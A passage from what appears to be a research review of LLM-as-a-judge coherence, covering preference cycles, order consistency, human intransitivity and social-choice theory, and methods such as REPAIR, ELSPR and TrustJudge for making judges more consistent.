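| Kind of question | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|
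| Factuality | 0.376 | 0.433 |
| Precise instructions | 0.405 | 0.571 |
| Mathematics | 0.376 | 0.287 |
| Safety | 0.346 | 0.286 |
| Staying on topic | 0.433 | 0.583 |

GPT-5-Chat was more coherent on mathematics and safety, and Qwen3-4B was more coherent on the other three categories. The same split appears on the easy tier, so it probably isn't due to chance. A developer who chose by overall score would pick Qwen3-4B even for grading mathematics, where GPT-5-Chat was more coherent.

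Ability may also matter less for some other forms of coherence. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether five models reached the same verdicts in 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.3, and increasing model size didn't directly improve consistency. Consistency was especially poor in languages with little training data, which is a more specific problem than low general ability.

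### Correlations with things other than human agreement

Some of the other strong correlations in this literature don't involve human labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges' verdicts using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each judge a weight, which reflects how sharply its verdicts separate the answers. The weights are learned without labels. On the news summaries of SummEval, the dataset that Liu and colleagues also used, a judge's weight correlated at 0.903 with its freedom from preference cycles.

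Each judge's weight depends on how well its verdicts fit the strengths that the model estimates from the whole panel. So the result roughly means that judges with fewer cycles agree more with the other judges. If most of the panel favored long summaries, a judge that consistently did the same could receive a high weight. But the study also reports that the weighted method beats simple averaging on standard evaluation datasets, which suggests that the weights capture something useful about quality.

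Feng and colleagues also compared coherence with results on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated contest in which a judge compares models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They resampled each judge's verdicts to see how much the scores varied. More coherent judges tended to give narrower margins of error, with correlations of 0.64 for IPI and 0.60 for TOV. But a narrow margin only means that the scores are precise, and a judge that consistently picked the longer answer could produce precise scores that put the models in the wrong order.

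### Judges that give scores

Most of this evidence concerns judges that compare two answers. Swapping the answers can't test a judge that scores them one at a time, so researchers have to check its consistency in other ways. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024; COLING 2025) tested whether scores stay the same when the judge scores an answer again and whether they agree across rating scales. For example, a judge that gives an answer 5 out of 5 shouldn't give it 4 out of 10.

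Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and four open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama-2, Mistral, Zephyr and Tulu-2). The judges rated 1,000 examples for each of four qualities (harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness). They used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, a five-step scale in words from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes or no. Lee and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, using five repeats at a high temperature for the first test.

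The judges' scores on the two number scales matched each other better than they matched the judges' ratings in words. Their yes/no verdicts matched their scores out of 10 poorly. So a judge can look coherent or incoherent depending on which scales the tester compares, and a judge that gives stable scores when asked repeatedly on one scale may not give matching scores on another.

Mistral was the most consistent judge on nearly every test, although GPT-3.5 matched or slightly beat it across scales on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues then checked how closely each judge's 1-to-5 scores followed GPT-4-Turbo's. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlations were:

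| Judge | One score | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Zephyr | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Tulu-2 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The most consistent judge also agreed most with GPT-4. But GPT-3.5's agreement with GPT-4 was fairly close to Mistral's, even though GPT-3.5 had low consistency on every quality except helpfulness. Lee and colleagues conclude that testers should treat consistency as a separate criterion. These comparisons don't measure agreement with people, because the standard was another language model, and a judge could match GPT-4 by sharing its biases.

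The right-hand column shows roughly how much random variation hurt each judge. Averaging removes random error, so a noisy judge should gain the most from it. Tulu-2 gained a lot, while Zephyr gained little. Lee and colleagues attribute Zephyr's small gain to its low consistency, but low consistency on repeats should have made the gain larger. More likely, Zephyr's typical scores differ from GPT-4's, which averaging can't fix.

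The study also complicates the explanation based on general ability. GPT-3.5's own answers scored 8.40 on MT-Bench and Llama-2's scored 6.27, but GPT-3.5 was only slightly more consistent on average as a judge. This doesn't fit well with the correlation of 0.91 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. However, five judges are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two studies measured consistency differently.

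The grading scale affects a judge's agreement with people as well as its consistency. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores were closest to people's on a scale of 0 to 5. A tester who compares two judges on different scales could therefore mistake an effect of the scale for a difference between the judges.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges that are more stable across repeated runs also agree better with humans. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on SummaC, a collection of datasets with human labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source. Llama 3.1 was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, and its accuracy varied more between runs. But Llama 3 8B in Tiwari's study and Qwen 3 8B in Norman and colleagues' study were highly repeatable and still agreed poorly with the labels used there.

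## Whether human preferences are themselves coherent

A coherent judge can match people's preferences perfectly only if those preferences are coherent too. If they aren't, a developer may have to choose between a judge that reproduces people's preferences, including the contradictions, and one that ranks answers consistently.

People's preferences could be incoherent in two ways. One person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Or each person might have a consistent ranking while the majority's preferences still form a cycle. Psychologists have looked for individual cycles since the 1950s, and most of those they have found are rare or disputed. Group cycles arise much more easily, because they don't require anyone to be irrational.

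### Experiments on individuals

Utility theory in economics gives each option a number and assumes that people choose the option with the higher number, so it needs transitive preferences. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) uses experimental evidence to argue that the theory can't even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations. But *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists May's experiment among seven that found no significant violation of transitivity.

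These experiments are hard to interpret because someone who usually picks A over B will sometimes pick B, so a single cycle could be a slip. Tversky therefore counted a person as preferring A to B only if they chose A more than half the time. If these majority choices never form a cycle, they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

Tversky had a theory of when people would violate transitivity. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise, so they ignore differences of three points or less and choose the more experienced applicant instead.

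| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 122 | 4 |
| Z | 124 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their greater experience, but prefers Z to X because a four-point difference is large enough to count. The rule is sensible for any one pair but produces a cycle across the three. A judge that puts accuracy first, but goes by style when two answers are about equally accurate, could produce the same kind of cycle.

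To test this, Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble *a*) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble *e*). Students saw the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences easy to ignore. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of the predicted pattern, and had them choose from each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly.

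One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but also chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Another said they chose by payoff when the chances were close and by the chances when they weren't. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, and the paper doesn't claim that people's preferences are intransitive in general. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a group of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the differences in probability were larger.

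### Cycles and changes of mind

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a change of mind can look like a cycle in Tversky's test. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

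A teacher choosing between any two of three places picks the one closer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the three places changes with the building. Each day's ranking is transitive, but her majority choices across days form a cycle.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which asks whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. In any such mixture, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. It follows that:

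P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and many of the later studies, they found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. For the student who chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time, the largest sum is 1.15, which is over the limit. But with only 20 choices per pair, the sum's standard error is about 0.16, so chance could explain the excess.

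Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, defend Tversky. They used his data and six replications to fit a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model fitted most participants well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as intransitive, since Ranyard and colleagues keep the definition that Regenwetter and colleagues reject. The options a person chooses most often from each pair can form a cycle even if the person has a consistent ranking at every moment, because that ranking can change. But there is no obvious reason why such changes would produce cycles in the predicted direction, and all the violations in Tversky's main experiment were in that direction.

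Later experiments tried to separate real cycles from slips. After correcting for errors, *Dominance and transitivity* found that about 3% of choice patterns violated transitivity. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found far more with lotteries that they had designed to produce cycles. Their design builds on a mathematical curiosity, which three lotteries with equally likely prizes can illustrate:

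- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Lotteries A, B and C each pay $5 on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. With some of Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, cycles were the most common pattern.

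Birnbaum (2021) used the same design and gave people each choice 60 times. Most participants' data were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

Some people have cyclic preferences, mostly when an experimenter has designed the options to produce them. This gives little support to the idea that a judge's cycles merely reflect cycles in individual people's preferences. But these experiments used gambles and other simple options. Chatbot answers differ from each other in many more ways, so people have more chances to change their criterion from one pair to the next.

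### A cycle made by three coherent people

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three annotators rank three answers like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the two-to-one majority labels form a cycle. The rankings have the same structure as those of the adviser with three classrooms, but they come from three people instead of one person on three days.

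The annotators give nine individual labels, three for each pair. A judge that copies the majority matches two labels on each pair, or six of nine. A transitive judge can match at most five. The ranking A over B over C, for example, matches two labels on A and B, two on B and C, but only one on A and C. A tester who looked only at human agreement would therefore prefer the judge whose preferences form a cycle.

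The two tests conflict in this case, because removing the cycle lowers the judge's agreement with people, whichever verdict the judge changes. In most of the earlier examples, a judge's contradictions were mistakes, and correcting the right ones would also have improved its agreement with people.

When the majority verdicts on three answers form a cycle, a judge that follows a ranking need lose agreement with at most one ninth of the individual labels, provided each annotator also has a ranking and labels every pair. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the three verdicts, so the majorities average at most two thirds, and the smallest can be no larger than that. Going against the smallest majority therefore loses at most a third of the labels on one of the three pairs. If that majority is 51 to 49, the loss is only two labels in 300. If the judge is scored against majority labels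 instead, it always loses one label in three, however small the majority.

How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on how much people disagree. If three annotators each ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle. Real annotators usually agree more than that, which makes cycles rarer. But six answers contain 20 sets of three, so random rankings of six answers would produce about one cyclic set per question on average.

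Whether majority preferences form a cycle also depends on the kind of disagreement. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their own ideal length. An odd number of such people can't produce a majority cycle. But when options differ in several ways at once, McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that majority cycles generally extend to almost all the options, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other.

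McKelvey's result concerns a continuous range of options, so it doesn't mean that the majority labels for six particular answers must form a cycle. It is more worrying for a developer who repeatedly changes a chatbot and adopts each version that a majority prefers to the previous one. Accuracy, length, tone and caution can all vary, so a long enough series of popular changes could in principle produce almost any combination of these.

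A single judge can also produce Condorcet's cycle. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. A judge that picks whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Majority voting isn't the only way to combine preferences, but every method has a similar problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions:

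- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they put C.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Any method that always produces a ranking must violate at least one of the conditions.

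Reward models don't meet the second condition. If a developer fits a standard reward model to Condorcet's nine labels, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If the developer leaves out the labels on C, A scores higher than B, because two of the three annotators prefer it. So labels on C change how the model compares A with B, even though the annotators' preferences between A and B stay the same.

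This may be worth accepting to get a coherent ranking. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the second condition "an unfortunate idea" and argues that economists didn't need to see the theorem as a disturbing paradox. The theorem also covers only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. If annotators score each answer, the average scores always give a ranking, but that ranking is meaningful only if a 7 from one person means about the same as a 7 from another.

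Arrow's theorem means that a developer can't expect "what people prefer" to define a ranking in every case, and that the result depends partly on how the labels are combined. It doesn't show that human labels are useless or that groups always have cyclic preferences. When people's rankings are similar enough, majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

### Cycles in human preference data

To find cycles in labels for chatbot answers, a researcher needs at least three answers to the same prompt and labels for each pair. A dataset with only two answers per prompt can't contain a cycle, however inconsistent the annotators are. Liu and colleagues show examples of cycles in real annotations, as well as labels that change with the order of the items or the direction of the question. They treat all three as noise.

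Counting cycles can also misrepresent how incoherent the labels are. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 items but reverses one pair. The reversal creates one three-item cycle if the two items are two places apart in the ranking, but 100 if they are the best and the worst. For eight summaries, as in Gupta and Kumar's study, reversing the best and worst would create six cycles. Sage's TOV avoids this problem because it counts changes rather than cycles.

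Feng and colleagues also used Sage to test people. They had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions from the benchmark:

| | IPI | TOV |
|---|---|---|
| People, easy tier | 0.145 | 2.24 |
| People, hard tier | 0.332 | 6.52 |

On the hard tier, only three of the thirteen LLM judges had a lower IPI than people, and six had a lower TOV. Feng and colleagues conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent.

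But the experiment doesn't measure whether any one person was consistent. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators so that nobody would remember an earlier verdict. A mismatch can therefore mean that an annotator was inconsistent or that two annotators disagreed. The IPI could be just as high if every annotator had a firm ranking but their rankings differed. An LLM judge's IPI compares the judge with itself, so it isn't comparable with the human figure. It would be fairer to give the two orders to two different LLMs, or to give both orders to the same person some weeks apart.

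The human IPI is better read as a measure of agreement between people. Two annotators gave the same verdict on about 86% of pairs in the easy tier and 67% in the hard tier, with ties allowed as a third option. The hard-tier figure is close to the 63% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between two people on MT-Bench when they included ties.

On the hard tier, the TOV figure for people is 6.5 changes needed per question. Mismatched pairs account for 15 × 0.332, or about 5.0, of these, so cycles and similar contradictions must account for the other 1.5. This remainder is below 0.9 for all thirteen LLM judges and about 0.3 for most of them. For people on the easy tier, it is less than 0.1.

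A likely explanation is that the verdicts on each question came from several people with different standards, as in Condorcet's example. Careless errors could also produce this pattern, and 50 questions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the pattern suggests that combining labels from different people creates contradictions that a single judge would mostly avoid, especially when the answers are close in quality.

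### Noise or real disagreement

Feng et al. and Liu et al. treat contradictions between labels mainly as noise. The claim that noisy labels limit how often a judge can agree with them depends on the same assumption, that each pair has a correct label which annotators sometimes miss.

The other view is that people often disagree because they want different things or understand the task differently. In Condorcet's example, people may disagree without anyone being in error. Averaging in such cases replaces everyone's preferences with the majority's rather than removing errors, and a judge that sides with the minority isn't making a mistake.

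Asking people to label the same pairs twice would help to separate random slips from stable differences between people. If two people agree on 67% of pairs only because both make random slips, each should also agree with themselves about 67% of the time. If they agree with themselves 95% of the time, most of the disagreement between them must come from stable differences. Those differences aren't necessarily matters of taste, since someone who never checks figures will make the same mistakes every time.

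Unclear instructions can also make people disagree. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which don't give enough context to tell what the speaker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Tasks of either kind may have no single correct answer. In the earlier tax example, the three annotators might have agreed if the instructions had specified whether accuracy or tone mattered more.

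### What forced choices do to the selection of judges

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when several ratings are reasonable but annotators may pick only one. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three reasons why ratings of the same item vary:

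1. People interpret the task or the item differently.
2. They make careless errors.
3. They think more than one rating is reasonable, but the form makes them choose.

Ordinary labels don't show which of these is happening. If half the annotators call a comment toxic and half don't, they may be firmly divided, or they may all think it could go either way and pick at random.

Forced choices can also make a good judge score poorly. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 20 are clearly fine, and 60 could reasonably be called either. Annotators who have to choose call these 60 fine. One judge recognizes all three groups but is more cautious, so it calls the 60 toxic. Another judge calls every comment fine. The first judge agrees with the annotators on 40 comments, and the second agrees with them on 80.

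| | Cautious judge | Judge that calls everything fine |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with people's forced choices | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Clearly toxic comments caught | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The usual test would rank the useless judge above the cautious one, because the cautious judge and the annotators resolve the unclear cases differently. If everyone could instead select all the ratings they found reasonable, the cautious judge would match the annotators on all 100 comments. Guerdan and colleagues call each such selection a "response set".

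Real cases are less extreme, but the effect can be large. Guerdan and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. In the largest gap they report, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In the earlier version, the performance measures included how often a judge made the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, and how accurately it estimated the share of toxic outputs. The result depends on accepting response sets as a better record of what people think.

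Response sets show when one person finds several ratings reasonable, but they don't settle a disagreement between people who each find only one rating reasonable. A tie option can't replace response sets in pairwise comparisons, because a tie means that two answers are equally good, whereas an annotator may think that A is clearly better for a beginner and B for an expert. Instructions that name the reader can settle such a case. Clearer instructions could also remove the cycle in Condorcet's example if one annotator was ranking by accuracy, one by clarity and one by brevity, but the ranking would then depend on which criterion the developer chose.

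## Whether making a judge more coherent makes it more accurate

If some of the contradictions in human labels reflect real disagreement, a judge without contradictions won't necessarily agree with people more often. More coherent judges tend to be more accurate, but that correlation doesn't show that making a judge more coherent would make it more accurate. To find out, researchers have to change a judge and measure its coherence and accuracy before and after.

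### What removing a contradiction can achieve

A pair whose verdict flips when the answers swap places earns half credit. If a developer gets the judge to pick the same answer both times, the pair earns either full credit or none. So if a change makes the judge stable on an extra share *d* of pairs, and the judge is right on a share *q* of those, its agreement with the labels rises by:

*d* × (*q* − ½)

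If ten more pairs in every hundred become stable and the judge gets 70% of them right, accuracy rises by two points. If the judge instead settled each of those pairs with a single coin toss, it would be just as consistent but on average no more accurate than before. Judges also contradict themselves most on close pairs, where *q* may not be far above one half.

Breaking cycles at random makes a judge less accurate. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs and makes its mistakes independently. When its verdicts on three answers form a cycle, two of the three verdicts are right in 80% of cases and only one is right in the rest, for an average of 1.8 correct verdicts. Reversing one verdict at random breaks the cycle but lowers the average to 1.6, because the reversed verdict was usually correct. A useful repair therefore needs information from outside the cycle, such as comparisons with other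 answers, the judge's confidence or human labels.

### Cleaning human labels with REPAIR

Liu and colleagues take that information from other comparisons. Their method, REPAIR, cleans the labels used to train a judge:

1. For each item, subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of comparisons it took part in.
2. Rank the items by this win-loss rate.
3. Generate a new set of comparisons from the ranking, in both orders. Optionally, add the opposite question ("Which is worse?").

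Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The win-loss rates are ⅓ for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D. The new labels put A above C, which reverses the annotators' preference. They also put B and C above D, although nobody compared either with D. The pair B and C gets no label because the two are tied.

The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries. The human labels contained few contradictions, so the researchers first flipped 10% of the labels at random. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the noisy labels or the repaired ones and tested it on 200 instances. Human agreement means agreement with individual labels, and all figures are percentages.

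| Training data | Human agreement | Transitivity, five items | Order consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired labels | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired labels and opposite questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

REPAIR made the judge more coherent than the noisy labels did, but it didn't bring the judge any closer to people. The clearest case is negation consistency, which rose by 27 points when the training data included opposite questions, while agreement stayed about the same. (Agreement only covers the question of which summary is better, so learning to answer the opposite question need not affect it.)

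The test could easily have missed a small benefit. Order consistency rose by 2.8 points, so even if the judge had been right on every newly consistent pair, that alone would have raised agreement by only 1.4 points. The standard error of an agreement figure is about three points if each of the 200 instances is one comparison, and still more than one point if each contains about six comparisons, as in the training data.

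Repairing the labels also more than doubled their number, from 14,800 to 30,900. When Liu and colleagues instead used a random sample of repaired labels the same size as the noisy set, transitivity again rose, from 92.4% to 96.3%, but human agreement fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. They attribute the fall to information lost in the sampling. The judge trained on noisy labels had an order consistency of 79.6% in this experiment and 88.4% in the main one, a larger difference than REPAIR made in the main experiment.

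Training on human labels, even noisy ones, produced the larger improvement. It raised agreement by six points and also increased transitivity and order consistency. By the formula used earlier to compare judges, the gain in order consistency accounts for nearly four of those six points, and better choices on stable pairs account for the rest.

One likely reason REPAIR added so little is that training already averages out random mistakes. The noisy labels passed the transitivity test 87.6% of the time, and the judge trained on them passed it 91.9% of the time. REPAIR can also throw away good labels. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, the win-loss rates of B and C are both zero, so the preference for B over C disappears. Elo and Bradley-Terry, two other ranking methods, keep such preferences. They gave agreement of 71.4% and 71.2%, against 70.5% for win-loss rates and 71.3% for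 noisy labels, but these differences are too small to mean much.

### Removing contradictory verdicts with ELSPR

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, so the small judge can learn the larger one's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out these contradictions before training. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, they counted the pair as a tie.

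Their method then looks for loops, where following the preferences and ties from one answer leads back to that answer. Within each group of answers connected by loops, it ranks the answers by their number of wins and discards every verdict that doesn't fit the ranking. They fine-tune the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

Yu and colleagues took answers from seven other models and measured incoherence as the share of answers that belong to such a group. Averaged over five training sets, this share was 64.3% for judges trained on all the verdicts and 50.5% for judges trained on the filtered ones. Both figures look high because the measure is strict. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly but contradicts itself on the best and the worst, all seven count as part of a loop. The measure therefore counts order flips as well as true cycles.

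Agreement with people barely changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%. It was measured against majority labels, each from three of four annotators. There were only about 650 pairs, so the standard error of each judge's score is nearly two points. Four of the five judges improved and none got worse, which is mildly encouraging, but all five were tested on the same questions, so their results aren't independent. There was probably room for a larger gain, because annotators agreed with one another about as often as in AlpacaFarm, where a perfect judge would match an estimated 83% of majority labels.

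As a control, the researchers removed 20% of the training data at random. When each judge was tested on questions from its own dataset, the judges trained after this random removal were incoherent 60.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for those trained on all the data and 46.7% for those trained on the filtered data. So the choice of which verdicts to remove explains the gain in coherence. But the researchers report only coherence for this control, so we can't tell whether that choice also explains the 0.6-point gain in agreement.

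The gain in coherence also depended on the prompt. When the judges could declare ties, filtering reduced the average share of answers in loops only slightly, from 78.5% to 75.1%, and increased the share on one of the five datasets.

Qwen2.5-Max, the large judge that supplied the training verdicts, had 68.0% of answers in loops but matched 68.9% of the majority labels. The small judges trained on its filtered verdicts were far more coherent but agreed with people slightly less.

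### Does transitivity help with sorting?

Coherence might help with ranking even if it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate. PairS, a method that Liu and colleagues tested, ranks answers with merge sort. It sorts small groups of answers, then merges them by repeatedly asking the judge to compare the top remaining answer from each of two groups. Like other sorting methods, it relies on the judge's preferences being transitive.

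They compared five judges' rankings of news summaries with rankings from human ratings. The last two columns are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Human agreement | Transitivity | Order consistency | Ranking, one order | Ranking, both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 59.9 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
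| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 76.1 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 96.2 | 71.0 | 38.9 | 41.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more transitive judges perform better with PairS. They cite Phi-3-mini, which agreed with people slightly less than GPT-3.5 but was more transitive and produced a slightly better ranking. But without averaging, the two rankings differ by only 0.4 points. Mistral-7B is stronger evidence against the conclusion, because it was the second most transitive judge and produced by far the worst ranking.

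Across the five judges, ranking quality has a rank correlation of 0.90 with human agreement on individual pairs and only 0.30 with transitivity. Five judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results fit the view that a judge has to be right about individual pairs before it can produce a good ranking.

Another experiment in the same paper tests the claim better because it keeps the underlying model the same. Liu and colleagues applied REPAIR to a document-search task and used the resulting judges to sort documents. The judge trained on repaired labels matched almost the same share of individual labels as the one trained on noisy labels (75.0% against 74.7%), but it was more transitive (91.3% against 86.7%) and more order-consistent. Its ranking also correlated better with the reference ranking (0.610 against 0.581). This is consistent with the idea that coherence helps a sorting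 algorithm make better use of equally accurate verdicts. However, the labels for this task came from GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't concern agreement with people.

### Averaging the two orders

The last column of the table shows a change that did make judges agree more with people. The researchers presented the answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to each answer, instead of asking for one verdict.

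Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better than answer B when A comes first, and 45% when A comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but A's average is 67.5%, so A wins. Averaging largely cancels the judge's bias toward whichever answer comes first, leaving its preference between the answers. The final verdict can't depend on the order because the calculation always uses both orders.

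This improved the ranking for all five judges, by 1.2 to 4.1 points. Judges with lower order consistency gained more, as expected if the method works by removing position bias. The rank correlation between order consistency and gain is −1 with the lower of the two conflicting figures for Phi-3-mini's order consistency, and −0.9 with the higher one.

The method succeeds because it uses a second question and the judge's confidence in each answer, in addition to forcing the judge to be consistent. In terms of the formula above, it settles conflicting pairs correctly more than half the time.

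### Using the judge's confidence with TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to both scores and comparisons, without further training. A judge normally reports its most likely score, which hides differences between answers. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both get a 4, although their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6. TrustJudge uses such averages, computed on a 100-point scale and converted back to five points.

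For comparisons, TrustJudge adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A, B and a tie 60%, 30% and 10% in one order and 40%, 50% and 10% in the other. The usual method sees two conflicting verdicts and records a tie. TrustJudge adds the numbers and picks A, by 100 to 80. (An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order in which the judge finds the text less surprising.)

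The researchers tested this on answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions, with labels that people had reviewed. A set of five answers counts as incoherent if it contains a cycle or a contradiction involving ties, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C.

| Judge | Incoherent sets of five | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
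| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Both measures improved for every judge, so this is the most favorable result for coherence. But the scoring favors TrustJudge, because the usual method turns each conflicting pair into a tie, and a tie counts as wrong whenever the label is a win for one side. Breaking these ties at random would make about half of them correct.

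Replacing wrong ties with coin tosses could therefore explain Llama-3.1-8B's whole gain of six points if the judge had wrongly declared ties on 12% of pairs. That rate wouldn't be surprising, since the same model gave contradictory judgments on 22% of pairs in Sage's easy tier. For Llama-3.1-70B, wrong ties on 2.4% of pairs would be enough to explain the gain. The main comparison doesn't include a coin-toss control, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgment.

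Random tie-breaking wouldn't also explain the gain in coherence, because random choices create cycles. TrustJudge must be breaking ties fairly systematically, which could reflect either an ability to detect quality or a consistent bias.

The evidence on scores is weaker. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of pairs on which its scores contradicted its direct comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of that fall is automatic, because a tied score counts as a contradiction unless the comparison is also a tie, and the new scores are averages, which rarely tie. Depending on the judge, the new score was closer than the old one to the reference score only 45% to 57% of the time on the five-point scale and 52% to 56% of the time on the 100-point scale.

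Wang and colleagues also used the scores to pick training data for two small models, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with a baseline model's. Using TrustJudge instead of ordinary five-point scores raised the win rate by 3.2 points for one model (20.9% to 24.2%) and 3.7 points for the other (15.1% to 18.8%). These gains suggest that the finer scores carry some useful information, at least as judged by another language model. The paper reports gains of 16.2 and 10.7 points over five-point scores, but those figures compare the trained models with the same models before this training.

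### Repairing a finished ranking

A developer can also remove contradictions from the verdicts afterwards, without changing the judge. Gupta and Kumar did this by finding the ranking that conflicts with the fewest of the judge's verdicts, which is the same idea as Sage's TOV. They ranked eight summarization systems this way and compared the result with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

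| Judge | Ranking by share of wins | Repaired ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

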